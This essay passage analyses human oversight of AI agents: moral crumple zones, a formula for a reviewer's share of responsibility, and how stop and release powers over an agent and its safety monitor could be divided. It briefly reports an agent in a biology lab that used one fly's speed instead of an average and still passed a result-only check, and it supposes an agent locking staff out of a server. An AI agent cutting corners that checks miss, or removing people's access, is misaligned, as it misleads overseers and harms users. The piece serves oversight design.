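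Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take misplaced blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. A reviewer who approves a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script is in a similar position.

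The EDPS guide describes how operators can lack the authority they appear to have. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge a complicated analysis. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

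In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply the criticism to AI agents. They argue that overseers need to know what the agent can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control its permissions and be able to intervene in time. The companies that build agents concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. However, being able to pause an agent is of little use to overseers who cannot tell when they should.

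Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes a case in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's speed instead of averaging the speeds of all the flies, and because that fly happened to be typical, the result fell within the permitted error. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved it. But checking the process can take a lot of work. In another study they describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

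These examples show how oversight fails, but not how often. The criticism is also a weaker argument against letting reviewers stop an agent than against requiring them to catch every error. Letting a reviewer stop an agent does no harm, provided the company does not conclude that a reviewer who didn't stop it approved of everything it did.

Liability law could move some of the cost away from the reviewer. Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew a planned AI liability directive in 2025, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised product liability rules. These require manufacturers to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases courts may presume that a product was defective. An injured person could then claim from the supplier without proving that a reviewer was careless. However, the rules compensate individuals, so a company will mostly have to rely on its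 contract if an agent deletes its production database.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020). Applied to a monitor and a reviewer, their measure is

person's share = H(Z | M) ÷ H(Z)

where Z is the outcome (the action runs or stays blocked), M is the monitor's verdict and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain an observer would be about the outcome before learning anything, and H(Z | M) is how uncertain the observer would still be after learning the monitor's verdict. If the verdict settles the outcome, the person's share is zero. If the verdict is no help in predicting the outcome, the share is 100%.

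The entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose a monitor flags half of all actions, and a reviewer with the final say on each action overrules the monitor's flags as often as its clearances.

| How often the reviewer follows the monitor | Reviewer's share in the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Always | 0% |
| 99% of the time | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 47% |
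| 50% of the time | 100% |

The reviewer in the first row has full legal authority but no influence. A company that blamed this reviewer for a harmful action would be creating a moral crumple zone, unless the reviewer had the time and information to disagree and neglected to do so.

The measure does not distinguish good influence from bad, so a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. In the running example, the careful reviewer, who sees only the 109 flagged actions and may release them, has a share of about 41%. The inattentive reviewer, who clears nearly everything, has a higher share, about 48%, because the monitor's flags then determine even less of what happens. Both figures are also averages, and neither reviewer had any influence over the harmful action that the monitor never flagged, because neither saw it.

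The calculation also gives no share to the manager who chose the threshold or the supplier who trained the monitor. It is most useful for checking a company's claim that people make the final decisions. If their measured share is 3%, either the monitor is excellent and people rightly follow it, or they are approving its verdicts by habit. Planted cases can help show which explanation is correct.

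In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and how responsible they felt, except when people who were poor at the task had a much better machine to help them. These people relied on the machine too little and took on more responsibility than was good for the results.

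### A human stop alongside a machine block

A human's power to stop an AI system is compatible in principle with a monitor's binding block, because both prevent actions from running. EU law already has a similar arrangement for biometric matches, which two people must confirm before an organisation can act on them. Either person can prevent action by declining to confirm the match, but neither can authorise it alone. The rule limits each reviewer's final say to protect the person being identified. It is a precedent for restricting a reviewer, but not for trusting a machine, because the second check comes from a human rather than a monitor.

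A company could divide the powers over an AI agent, with some held by an authorised official such as a duty manager or a security lead. Existing products have some rules that an ordinary user cannot lift.

| Power | Monitor | Reviewer | Authorised official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent or refuse an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release an ordinary block | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release a binding block | No | No | Yes, with a recorded reason |
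| Change the rules or switch off the monitor | No | No | Yes |

The arrangement can still fail when stopping requires an action. Suppose a reviewer halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases. To leave the records usable, the agent has to undo the last batch by deleting copies, but the monitor blocks the deletion. The reviewer has stopped the agent but has not brought the system to a safe state, as Article 14 would require of a high-risk system. The stop procedure should therefore run outside the monitor's control, and the company should test it in advance on a copy of the system.

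A similar conflict arises when a reviewer wants to undo harm already done. If the agent has locked staff out of a server, the monitor may classify restoring their access as a suspicious change of permissions. The reviewer needs a way to make the repair by hand or to reach the official quickly. The monitor can also fail outright and block everything, so the official must be able to switch it off without its approval. Agents should not run unchecked in the meantime, so the company can pause them or have people approve each action until the monitor works again.

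Responsibility should follow the same division. The reviewer answers for releases that they had the time and information to judge, and the official answers for binding blocks, including the harm those blocks cause when the monitor is wrong. This only works if someone who can lift a block is available at all hours, because the monitor's decision is final until that person can be reached.
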